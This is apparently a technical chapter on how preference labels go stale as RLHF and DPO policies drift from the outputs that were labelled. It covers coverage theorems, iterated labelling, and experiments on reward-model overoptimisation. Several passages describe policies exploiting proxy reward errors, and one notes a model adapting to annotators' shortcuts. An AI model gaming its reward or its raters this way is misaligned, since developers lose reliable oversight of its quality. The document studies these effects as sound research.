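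Shang and colleagues also show that some reward model errors help training. A policy can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre response that it already gives often, because training keeps making that response more likely at the expense of better but rarer ones. A reward model that underrates the mediocre response can prevent this. The analysis covers one prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies, but it is a good reason not to treat every error on new outputs as equally serious.

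### What coverage guarantees

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked out how much of the possible output the labels must cover for fine-tuning to succeed. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, true rewards are bounded, and the labelled responses come from the reference policy. They also assume that the learned reward fits those responses well, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities.

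Their strongest condition is global coverage. It requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$ and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \leq C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

When this holds, DPO falls short of the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective by at most order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. When it fails, a policy can fit the labels well and still have an objective of minus infinity. The proof uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference policy. A DPO policy can slightly lower the probabilities of the first two, which barely worsens its fit, and move the freed probability to the third. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the DPO loss doesn't reflect this because the third response does not appear in the data.

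Ordinary language models technically satisfy global coverage because they give every string nonzero probability. But the gibberish string from the earlier example has probability $e^{-200}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would be at least $e^{200}$, making the guarantee useless. The infinite loss in the proof is best read as the limiting case of very large finite losses.

Song and colleagues need only local coverage for what they call online RLHF. The bound on the ratio has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. They assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping, and show that the trained policy then stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference policy. Its shortfall is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the largest ratio within that distance. $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$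 is never larger than the global constant and can be far smaller.

"Online" here means that the policy generates responses during training and the existing reward model scores them, with no new human labels. The theorem therefore shows that old labels are enough if the source policy covers the region that fine-tuning can reach. The advantage over DPO comes from applying the KL penalty to the policy's own responses.

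The guarantee is useful only if $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small, and a KL limit doesn't ensure this. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted divergence is 20 nats, but even a small average divergence allows a very large ratio for some responses. Song and colleagues note that the ratio for a response can be as large as $\exp(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}/\pi(y\mid x))$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the permitted divergence. At 1 nat, a response that the new policy gives a tenth of the time could be about 22,000 times as likely as before.

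They also tested the explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty on the policy's own unlabelled responses. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the penalty reduced divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. Both runs used the same labels, so part of what looks like a problem with old labels can be a failure to restrain the policy on unlabelled responses.

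### Why each on-policy batch improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare a developer who takes all labels from the source policy with one who labels each new policy's outputs in turn. Their target is the optimal policy for the true reward at a given $\beta$. They measure coverage by how much the features of responses vary under each policy. If the source policy nearly always writes the same kind of answer, pairs of its responses differ little in the features that matter for the target policy, and the coverage constant $C$ is large. (A large $C$ means poor coverage.)

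Any method that learns only from $n$ source-policy pairs has a proven limit on its accuracy. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least of order $C/n$, up to a cap, and changing the loss function cannot avoid this. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to $\varepsilon$, the developer needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

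On-policy DPO does much better. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, annotators label them, and DPO trains on that batch, with the original model as its reference. If every batch is larger than a threshold proportional to $C$, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor that does not depend on $C$. In the number of labels needed, $C$ is then multiplied by only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

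Coverage changes as the policy changes. The first batch comes from the source policy and is relatively uninformative, but if it is large enough, it moves the policy towards the target. The new policy gives good responses more often, so the next batch contains more comparisons that help distinguish them. Those labels reduce the error further, and the batch after that is more informative still.

The proof describes this with a recursion. Let $r_k$ bound the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds. The next squared bound, $r_{k+1}^2$, is proportional to $C(r_k)/n$, where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage constant at distance $r$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. As an illustration, take $C(r) = e^{2r}$, start at a distance of 3, and choose a batch size for which $r_{k+1}^2 = 0.01\,e^{2r_k}$. Applying the same formula to pooled source-policy labels gives a comparison:

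| Batches labelled | Distance if all come from the source policy | Distance if each comes from the latest policy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With batches a fifth as large, the first step would give a bound of 4.5, which is worse than the starting distance, so the process would not be guaranteed to improve. This is why the theorem requires a minimum batch size. Kim and colleagues also suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between.

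They then propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. In each round, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. Following a principle from experimental design, the fixed distribution is chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. In the first round, the fixed half ensures that the updated policy has good coverage, whatever the source policy. In the second, the updated policy's own outputs make the estimate precise. For $d$ features and parameters within a distance $R$, the number of labels needed is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the source policy's coverage.

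The sampler is mainly of theoretical interest for now. It requires known features and, for each prompt, a calculation over every possible response. The fixed distribution might also include strange responses that annotators would struggle to compare. Kim and colleagues' main experiments test on-policy training instead.

In one experiment, a model with 1.4 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model replaced human labellers. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data. In another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered general requests, again with a reward model as labeller. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, started at 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, and three rounds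 of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in turn.

These results agree with the theory, but the theory assumes that both methods use the same number of labels. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy run used five sets of labelled pairs, one from each round, while the off-policy run reused one set five times. Some of the gain may therefore have come from having more labels rather than newer outputs.

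Kim and colleagues also analyse reward distillation, which trains the policy to match a reward model's score differences instead of yes-or-no preferences. Score differences carry no sampling noise, so learning is faster, but the policy's error can't fall below the reward model's. On-policy DPO has the same limitation, because the policy converges to the wrong preferences if the labeller's judgements are wrong. Generating new responses does not correct an old reward model's errors if that model also labels the new responses.

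Repeated rounds can increase the optimization pressure on those errors. REBEL, a distillation method, uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If each round succeeds, the tilt toward high reward compounds, and after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(Kr/\beta)$, as if $\beta$ were $K$ times smaller. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already absorbed reached 44.1% in the fifth round. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

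The theorems about on-policy DPO depend on strong assumptions. They cover linear softmax policies, in which each response has fixed features and training adjusts only the weights on them, whereas training a real language model also changes the features. The target policy must belong to the same class, and the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with annotators who judge new responses as reliably as old ones. The lower bound concerns a source policy chosen to make learning difficult, and a well-trained SFT model may be a much better starting point.

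The assumption about the target policy also means that this theory addresses a different problem from Ackermann and colleagues' argument. Kim and colleagues assume there is no misspecification, so the benefit they prove comes entirely from making better use of a finite set of labels. Labels on new outputs could therefore help even if a reward model could represent human judgement perfectly.

### When old labels still work

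Reward models do generalise beyond the outputs they were trained on. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments with early assistants, almost all the labelled responses came from models with 52 billion parameters. The researchers expected this to make smaller policies hard to train, because their outputs looked quite different. Yet policies more than fifty times smaller still improved. Training was less stable for the smaller models, which the researchers attributed to the mismatch between their outputs and the labelled ones.

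This is evidence that labels can remain useful after the outputs change, but it comes from a fairly favourable case. Responses from a small model are mostly worse than the labelled ones, and a reward model may be better at recognising familiar faults than at ranking responses that surpass any it was trained on. Fine-tuning a strong model eventually requires the reward model to rank such responses.

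Song and colleagues give a simple account of how generalisation can succeed. Suppose three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the true reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The features change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third. If labels establish that the second is better than the first by 1 point, the third must be better than the second by 1 point, even though no annotator saw the third response. DPO can then correctly raise the probability of the third response, which is outside its data, while lowering the probabilities of the two responses in its data.

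But the reward model in the paragraph-counting example made the same inference. It learned that two paragraphs were better than one and extrapolated to three, where annotators' preferences reversed. Labels on the first two responses can't distinguish these cases, because whether the extrapolation is right depends on what people think of the third.

Anthropic's preference models also failed on some text from outside their training distribution. The researchers wrote a test question about how US presidential elections work, with two possible answers, one an admission of not knowing and the other a fluent explanation with subtle inaccuracies. The preference models strongly favoured the inaccurate explanation. The researchers thought the models might have failed so badly because a person had written that answer, whereas all the responses in their training data came from language models.

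## How the mismatch is measured

Anthropic's researchers could identify the failure on the election question because they already knew which answer was wrong. During ordinary fine-tuning, nobody has a correct judgement for each new response. Developers can ask people for new comparisons or look for warning signs in what they already have, such as disagreement between reward models or a change in the policy's outputs. Looking for warning signs is cheaper and useful, but most of these methods detect only some kinds of error.

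### Comparing snapshots of the policy

A developer can save copies of the policy during training, ask people to compare them, and check their choices against the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues ran this test on their final assistants in 2022. Crowdworkers talked to two snapshots at once. Each snapshot offered a reply at every turn, and the worker picked one. The researchers turned the win counts into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess:

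$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

$E_A$ and $E_B$ are the Elo ratings of the two snapshots. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A gap of 1 in reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so the scores recorded during training give a predicted rating for each snapshot.

Crowdworkers preferred the later snapshots, but by considerably less than the reward model predicted. The two measurements also used different conversations. During training, the researchers scored the policy on held-out prompts, where it added a single reply to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' chats, the snapshots had written the earlier replies too.

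To find out how much the change of conversations mattered, the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations. They averaged its scores for each snapshot, and they also recalculated the Elo ratings by counting the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the winner. They did the second calculation because adding up score gaps can overstate a lead. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, A's true lead over C may be less than 4. The two calculations gave similar results, so adding up score gaps was not the main problem. The change of conversations explained a significant part of the gap between the reward model's predictions and the crowdworkers' preferences.

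So most of this experiment's evidence about distribution shift concerns contexts. It doesn't show that the reward model had become that much worse at judging new replies to familiar prompts. The gap that remained on the crowdworkers' own conversations is better evidence of misjudgement, because there the reward model and the people were comparing the same replies. But that gap doesn't measure mismatch alone, since a reward model can also misjudge familiar replies.

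Snapshot tests need a lot of labels. With 1,000 independent comparisons between two evenly matched snapshots, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or 22 Elo points. But the comparisons in a chat are not independent, because the same worker makes several of them about the same topic.

### Reward models trained on separate halves

Bai and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require new feedback, so they randomly split their existing labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the outputs with the other. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of held-out examples before comparing the two models' scores.

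The two reward models agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the one the policy was optimising gave higher scores. The researchers repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

This method works because the second reward model has different accidental errors. If a poor kind of response happened to win its only comparison in one half of the labels, it probably didn't also win by chance in the other. But the method doesn't detect errors common to both halves. In the paragraph-counting example, each half would give a weight of about 0.35, and both reward models would score three paragraphs higher than two.

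When two reward models share some of their errors, the gap between their scores understates the problem. In the earlier case of 16 equally good responses, the top-scoring one is overrated by 0.88 on average. If half of the error variance is common to both models, the second will overrate the same response by 0.44, so the developer will see a gap of 0.44, half the true error.

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that correlated failures made these experiments inconclusive. The result also may not transfer directly to full training, because each reward model was trained on only half of the labels, which makes accidental errors larger, and the policies could write at most 32 tokens per response.

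### Accuracy by source of the responses

Another approach is to group labelled pairs by the model that generated them and measure how often the reward model picks the annotator's choice in each group. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from their initial assistant, 70% on pairs from the same assistant with best-of-$n$ sampling (usually $n = 16$), and 67% on pairs from a series of RLHF policies that they replaced roughly every week.

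The researchers interpreted this fall as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model had trained on labels from all three sources, so the fall is weak evidence that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its labels.

Even a perfect reward model would lose accuracy if the responses in each pair became closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better response 74% of the time when the true scores differ by 1.05, and 67% of the time when they differ by 0.71. If every pair from the initial assistant had the larger gap and every pair from the RLHF policies had the smaller one, disagreement among annotators would explain the whole drop in accuracy.

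Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three possible reasons. Only one is a problem of coverage, namely that the dataset contained few excellent responses to learn from. The other two are that telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

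The third group was also the smallest, with about 22,000 comparisons, while the initial assistant had 44,000 and best-of-$n$ sampling had 52,000. The smaller size probably made only a small difference to accuracy, since doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by roughly one percentage point in a fit to their earlier helpfulness data.

A better test scores two reward models on the same new pairs, one trained with labels from the same source as those pairs and one without. Noise and close calls affect both scores, so the difference between them shows how much the labels from that source help. The Meta figures from autumn 2024 come close to this design because they compare, on the same October batch, reward models trained with and without October labels. For a clean result, the two training sets should also be the same size, and neither should include the pairs used for scoring.

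### Simulations with a gold reward model

Human labels are too expensive for tracking quality over a whole training run, so Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, optimised policies against these proxies, and tracked the gold score as the policies changed.

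The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, measured from the initial policy, the researchers fitted these curves to it:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, $\alpha$ controls the early rise, and $\beta$ controls the later decline. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

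Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using up to 1,000 draws before they ran the experiment with 60,000, and the new results matched the curve's prediction. They were less sure of the reinforcement learning curve near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

They linked the decline in gold score to the proxy's failures on responses outside its training data, since selecting on random errors would slow the rise in gold score but not reverse it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits the idea that they generalise better, but this is an interpretation of a fitted coefficient. The researchers did not compare old labels with new ones at the same point in training, which would have shown directly how much of the decline came from outdated labels.

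More labels helped, but the proxies barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of labels gave a substantial improvement, while training four times on the same labels gave none. The effect of dataset size on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was too irregular to describe with a formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, the gain over the initial policy is at most

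$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about unlabelled responses, so a policy can do no better than choose the best labelled one. The expected maximum of $N$ such rewards exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which gives the second term in the formula up to a small correction. The first term, $K$, is the usual square-root limit.

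Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 comparisons. That many would support about 13 nats of divergence if every labelled response were relevant to every prompt, and about 6.4 nats if only one in 1,000 were. Doubling the number of labels adds at most 0.7 nats, so the number needed grows exponentially with the divergence a developer wants.

They tested the square-root-logarithmic form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation, with and without noise in the labels. The theory leaves out generalisation, which is the main reason old labels can work, and a good fit to a slowly growing curve doesn't justify leaving it out. All the compared outputs came from the reference policy, so the law describes how much old labels can achieve, not how much newer ones would add.

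Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, replacing gold scores with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Unlike human annotators, a gold model can score every response at every step at almost no cost. But its scores are treated as correct by definition, which limits what we can learn about human labels from the simulations. The gold model that Gao and colleagues used was trained mostly on comparisons of supervised models' outputs, so a heavily optimised policy could produce responses unlike the training data of both the gold model and the proxy. If both models overrate a response that people would dislike, the simulation records an improvement.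 Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real annotators because reward models may be correlated with each other. The simulation can also make the opposite error, counting it as a mismatch when a proxy fails to learn a quirk of the gold model that doesn't reflect any human preference.

The simulation also assumes that judging stays equally easy. It leaves out annotators' fatigue, the subtle mistakes they miss in long answers, and changes in the standards they apply. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, it also leaves out the difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

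### Distances between old and new outputs

Some measurements track only how far the policy or its scores have moved. KL divergence is the easiest of these to obtain, and it is useful for following one training method over time. But Gao and colleagues advised against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produces much more divergence than best-of-$n$. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

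The density ratio for a single response is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{src}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{src}}$ is the source policy. It is the importance weight before any adjustment. In the summary example, the ratio is 0.14 for a short plain summary, 1.43 for a paragraph and 25 for a bulleted list, so it identifies which outputs have too few labels, which an average would hide. The spread of the ratios also determines the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels equivalent to the reweighted dataset.

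To calculate the ratio, a developer needs the source policy's probabilities, or those of each source model if the labeled responses came from several. The ratio also treats each exact string as a different response, even when two strings mean the same thing. If each of 300 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 380 times as likely, even if only the model's preferred wording has changed. A reward model that handles paraphrases well might still score the new version accurately.

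Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the distance between scores. They pointed out that two reward models can have similar averages while differing in the highest scores, which influence the policy most. They rescaled the proxy and gold scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

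$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,g)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two proxy scores, $g$ and $g'$ are two gold scores, and $k$ is a similarity function that is largest when its inputs are equal and falls smoothly as they move apart. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero.

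The experiment used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored responses to 2,000 held-out instructions. They repeated the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and policy training four times, restarting from the SFT model each time. In every cycle, the discrepancy fell until the policy's outputs resembled the labelled ones, then rose as the policy moved further away. The rise was fastest in the first cycle. A mismatch between labels and outputs would produce this pattern, though the experiment tested only a small simulated system.

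But MMD compares the two models' scores as collections, ignoring which response received which score. Suppose the proxy gives three responses $-1$, 0 and 1, and the gold model gives them 1, 0 and $-1$. The distributions are identical and the MMD is zero, yet the models rank every pair in opposite orders. A low MMD therefore doesn't prove that the proxy is accurate. Wolf and colleagues also plotted the average scores. A rank correlation on the same responses would detect the reversal directly.

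A developer can also look for unusual responses in a network's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The vector $h$ contains the activations for a new text, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations for familiar texts. A text scores highly if it differs from the mean in a direction in which familiar texts vary little.

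Bai and colleagues used this idea to recognise harmful requests as outliers among ordinary requests for help. A modified version of the distance worked better than the standard one at every model size and every layer they tried. A simple classifier on the activations did better still once it had a few harmful examples. However, they were sorting users' requests, not looking for responses that a reward model would misjudge. Applying the method to a reward model's activations on labelled and new responses would be straightforward, but it would identify unfamiliar responses, which may be easy to judge, and could miss misleading ones that look normal.

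### Fixed benchmarks and results after training

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that performance on held-out pairs predicts how well a reward model withstands optimisation, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. However, their reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of responses as those in the held-out pairs.

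*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction across a wider range of reward models. On most of its prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three worse ones. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores corresponded well to best-of-$n$ sampling results but less reliably to PPO results. Policies did worse when they and the reward model came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

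A fixed benchmark can't be used to predict this, because its responses stay the same whichever policy the developer plans to train. However, the finding is only indirect evidence about old labels, because a reward model's lineage depends on the language model it was built from, while its labels may compare outputs from many other models. A difference in lineage could also affect training in ways unrelated to coverage.

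*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of responses can matter. The systems it compares include a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs, and an AI judge, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers measured each system's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On RewardBench 2, the reward model scored 0.153 and the judge 0.214. On a set of answers sampled from other language models, the judge did better, scoring 0.184 to the reward model's 0.217. A developer who relied on RewardBench 2 alone would have picked the system that did worse on the sampled answers. The tasks differ as well as the responses, so the comparison doesn't measure mismatch alone.

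### Calibration on the policy's own samples

A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. Checking this on a policy's latest outputs normally requires people to assess them, but in mathematics a program can compare the final answer with an answer key.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used this shortcut to track two AI judges during reinforcement learning. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,584 problems. Both judges used the same 27-billion-parameter language model, but one had an extra component trained to output probabilities for a list of options. The researchers calibrated both judges on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left them unchanged while the policy trained.

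To calculate the expected calibration error, they divided each judge's probabilities into ten equal ranges, measured the gap between the average prediction and the true share of correct answers in each, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each range. Over 25,600 answers per run, the error was 0.074 for the judge with the extra component and 0.141 for the judge without it. The first judge's average prediction stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit that judge.

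In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start. This change of prompts was enough to raise the same judge's calibration error to 0.11. The judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It was still fairly good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The judge's calibration has a limited effect on training because GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so an error that raises all their scores equally cancels out. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge solved 76.8% of a set of test problems, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the other judge, a difference that could be due to chance.

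These are single runs, and the company that employs both researchers built the better judge. Each judge also scored the outputs of the policy it was training, so the two error figures come from different sets of answers. More importantly, the experiment used mathematical answers, which are right or wrong, and involved no human preferences, such as which of two summaries is better, on which people can reasonably disagree. The method is a good model for testing human labels. Developers would compare the reward model's predicted probabilities with people's choices between the latest outputs.

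### Which measurements need new human labels

Snapshot comparisons always need new human labels. Measuring accuracy or calibration on the current policy's outputs also requires them, unless an answer key can replace human judgement. Developers can train split reward models, run gold-model simulations, calculate distances and use existing benchmarks without new labels. None of these methods can establish what people think of the new responses, but a sudden divergence between split reward models or a cluster of very high density ratios is a good reason to collect new labels.

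A basic check can be small. A developer needs around 160 labelled pairs from each of the old and new policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 72% to 57%, about the size of the drop at Meta. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 74% to 70%, the developer needs almost 2,000 pairs from each.

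## Collecting labels again on the current model's outputs

The most direct way to fix outdated labels is to have people label the current model's outputs. But the new labels soon become outdated too, because training on them changes the model again. Developers therefore repeat the cycle of labelling and training, which is called iterated RLHF.

### The loop step by step

Wolf and colleagues write the cycle as an algorithm. Let $\pi_0$ be the SFT model. Round $k$ starts with the policy from the previous round, $\pi_{k-1}$:

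1. Sample two responses from $\pi_{k-1}$ to each prompt in a set.
2. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better. These are the new labels, $\tilde D_k$.
3. Combine $\tilde D_k$ with the labels from earlier rounds to make a training set, $D_k$.
4. Train a new reward model $r_k$ on $D_k$, starting from the same checkpoint as in every other round.
5. Train a policy against $r_k$, with a KL penalty, to get $\pi_k$.
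6. Go back to step 1 with $\pi_k$.

In the A/B/C example, 10,000 new labels on the current policy's outputs would add about 2,500 comparisons between two bulleted lists to the original 4. If all of these compared the same two kinds of list, the standard error of the estimated score difference would fall from about 1 to 0.04.

The labels are always one round behind the policy. Those in $\tilde D_k$ describe the outputs of $\pi_{k-1}$, and step 5 uses them to produce $\pi_k$, whose outputs annotators have not yet seen. Repeating the loop helps if each new policy stays closer to the labelled outputs than a policy from a single long training run would.

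Step 3 keeps the old labels, and the paragraph-counting example shows why. After the first round, the policy mostly writes three paragraphs and has an average true score of 0.12. Suppose the developer labels an equal number of pairs from this policy and then restarts training from the original model. With both sets of labels, the fitted weight on the number of paragraphs is about 0.09 and the next policy's true score is 0.51, almost the highest possible with this reward model. With only the new labels, the weight is about −0.9, because nearly every informative pair compares two paragraphs with three. The next policy then writes a single paragraph almost every time, and its true score is close to zero. A real reward model is much more flexible, so discarding the old labels should do less damage than it does here, but the reward model must still accurately score the kinds of response a restarted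 policy gives early in training.

### Games and simulated robots

The first influential test of repeated labelling used Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour. While people made these comparisons, the agent trained against the current reward model, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

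The researchers collected labels fastest at the start, when the reward model had the least training, and then slowed down. The rate was inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so each doubling of the run's length added roughly the same number of labels. This schedule left some labels for situations the agent reached only later.

To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained other agents with labels only on behaviour from the beginning of training. A program generated 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game from the task's true reward, so annotators' mistakes could not affect the comparison. The agents with early labels did badly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The researchers' explanation is that the situations the agent encountered kept changing, so a reward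 model trained on the earliest ones captured only part of the true reward.

This is strong evidence that old labels can fail, but the agents began with random behaviour, which includes almost no skilled play to label. An SFT model already writes plausible answers, so labels on those answers should cover far more of what it writes after training.

### Summaries and story continuations

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches on language models. In their "online" runs, annotators labelled the current policy's outputs throughout training. Their "offline" runs used the same number of labels, all on the original model's outputs.

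The online runs followed a fixed schedule. Before training episode $n$, the researchers required at least this many labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N-N_0)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right]$$

$N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, $N$ is the final total, and an episode is one response to one prompt. Half of the later labels were due in the first 29% of the run, and training paused if the annotators fell behind. The researchers trained the reward model once at the start and retrained it 19 times, each time the same number of new labels had come in, so most of the retraining also happened early. Each time, they started again from the original language model and went through all the labels once.

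Annotators preferred the online model's summaries. On news articles, it won 65% of comparisons against the offline model when each used 60,000 labels. For Reddit posts, the paper reports 71% in its introduction but 64% in its table of results. Online labels made no clear difference when the models continued a story in a particular style. With 5,000 labels each, the two models tied at 50% for positive sentiment, and the online model won 52% of comparisons for vivid description.

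The style policies had also moved far from the original model, by 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. At 6 nats, every response could be of a kind that the original model gave once in 400 attempts, so a small shift doesn't explain the tie. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tie may be related to how little data the style tasks needed. Performance was about the same with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labels, and earlier research had shown that a pretrained model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. A reward model that recognises cheerful text can probably recognise it even in a kind of passage that no annotator has compared.

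Judging a summary is harder because the reward model must check it against the source text to tell whether it is accurate and covers the important points. Labels on the original model's summaries may not teach a reward model to spot the mistakes a different policy makes. The researchers read the offline model's summaries of Reddit posts and found that many were inaccurate.

The size of the online model's lead is uncertain for two reasons. First, results varied between training runs. The online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000, which the researchers attributed to noise. Second, the annotators came from the same labelling service that supplied the training labels. They also preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, apparently because they could judge a summary quickly by checking whether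 it was copied. Continuous labelling gives a model more opportunities to adapt to such shortcuts, so some of the online model's lead may reflect annotators' habits rather than better summaries.

### From continuous collection to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they needed online labels to produce their best summaries, but they no longer wanted to collect them continuously. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all depended on one another, so a fault in any of them stopped the whole run, and it was hard to change one without disturbing the others.

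Quality control was the more serious problem. The labelling company, Scale AI, mixed in test questions that used the original model's outputs and had answers trusted annotators had already agreed on. At first, annotators couldn't tell these questions apart from the real work, but as fine-tuning changed the model, the test questions began to look different. Checks also took time, so the reward model might already have been trained on some of a careless annotator's labels by the time the company identified that person.

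An earlier version of the project used ratings from 1 to 10 instead of comparisons. The ratings drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the policy's changing outputs. A 7 from the first week could therefore mean something different from a 7 from the last week, so combining them would be risky. Comparisons avoid this problem because an annotator judges both responses at the same time.

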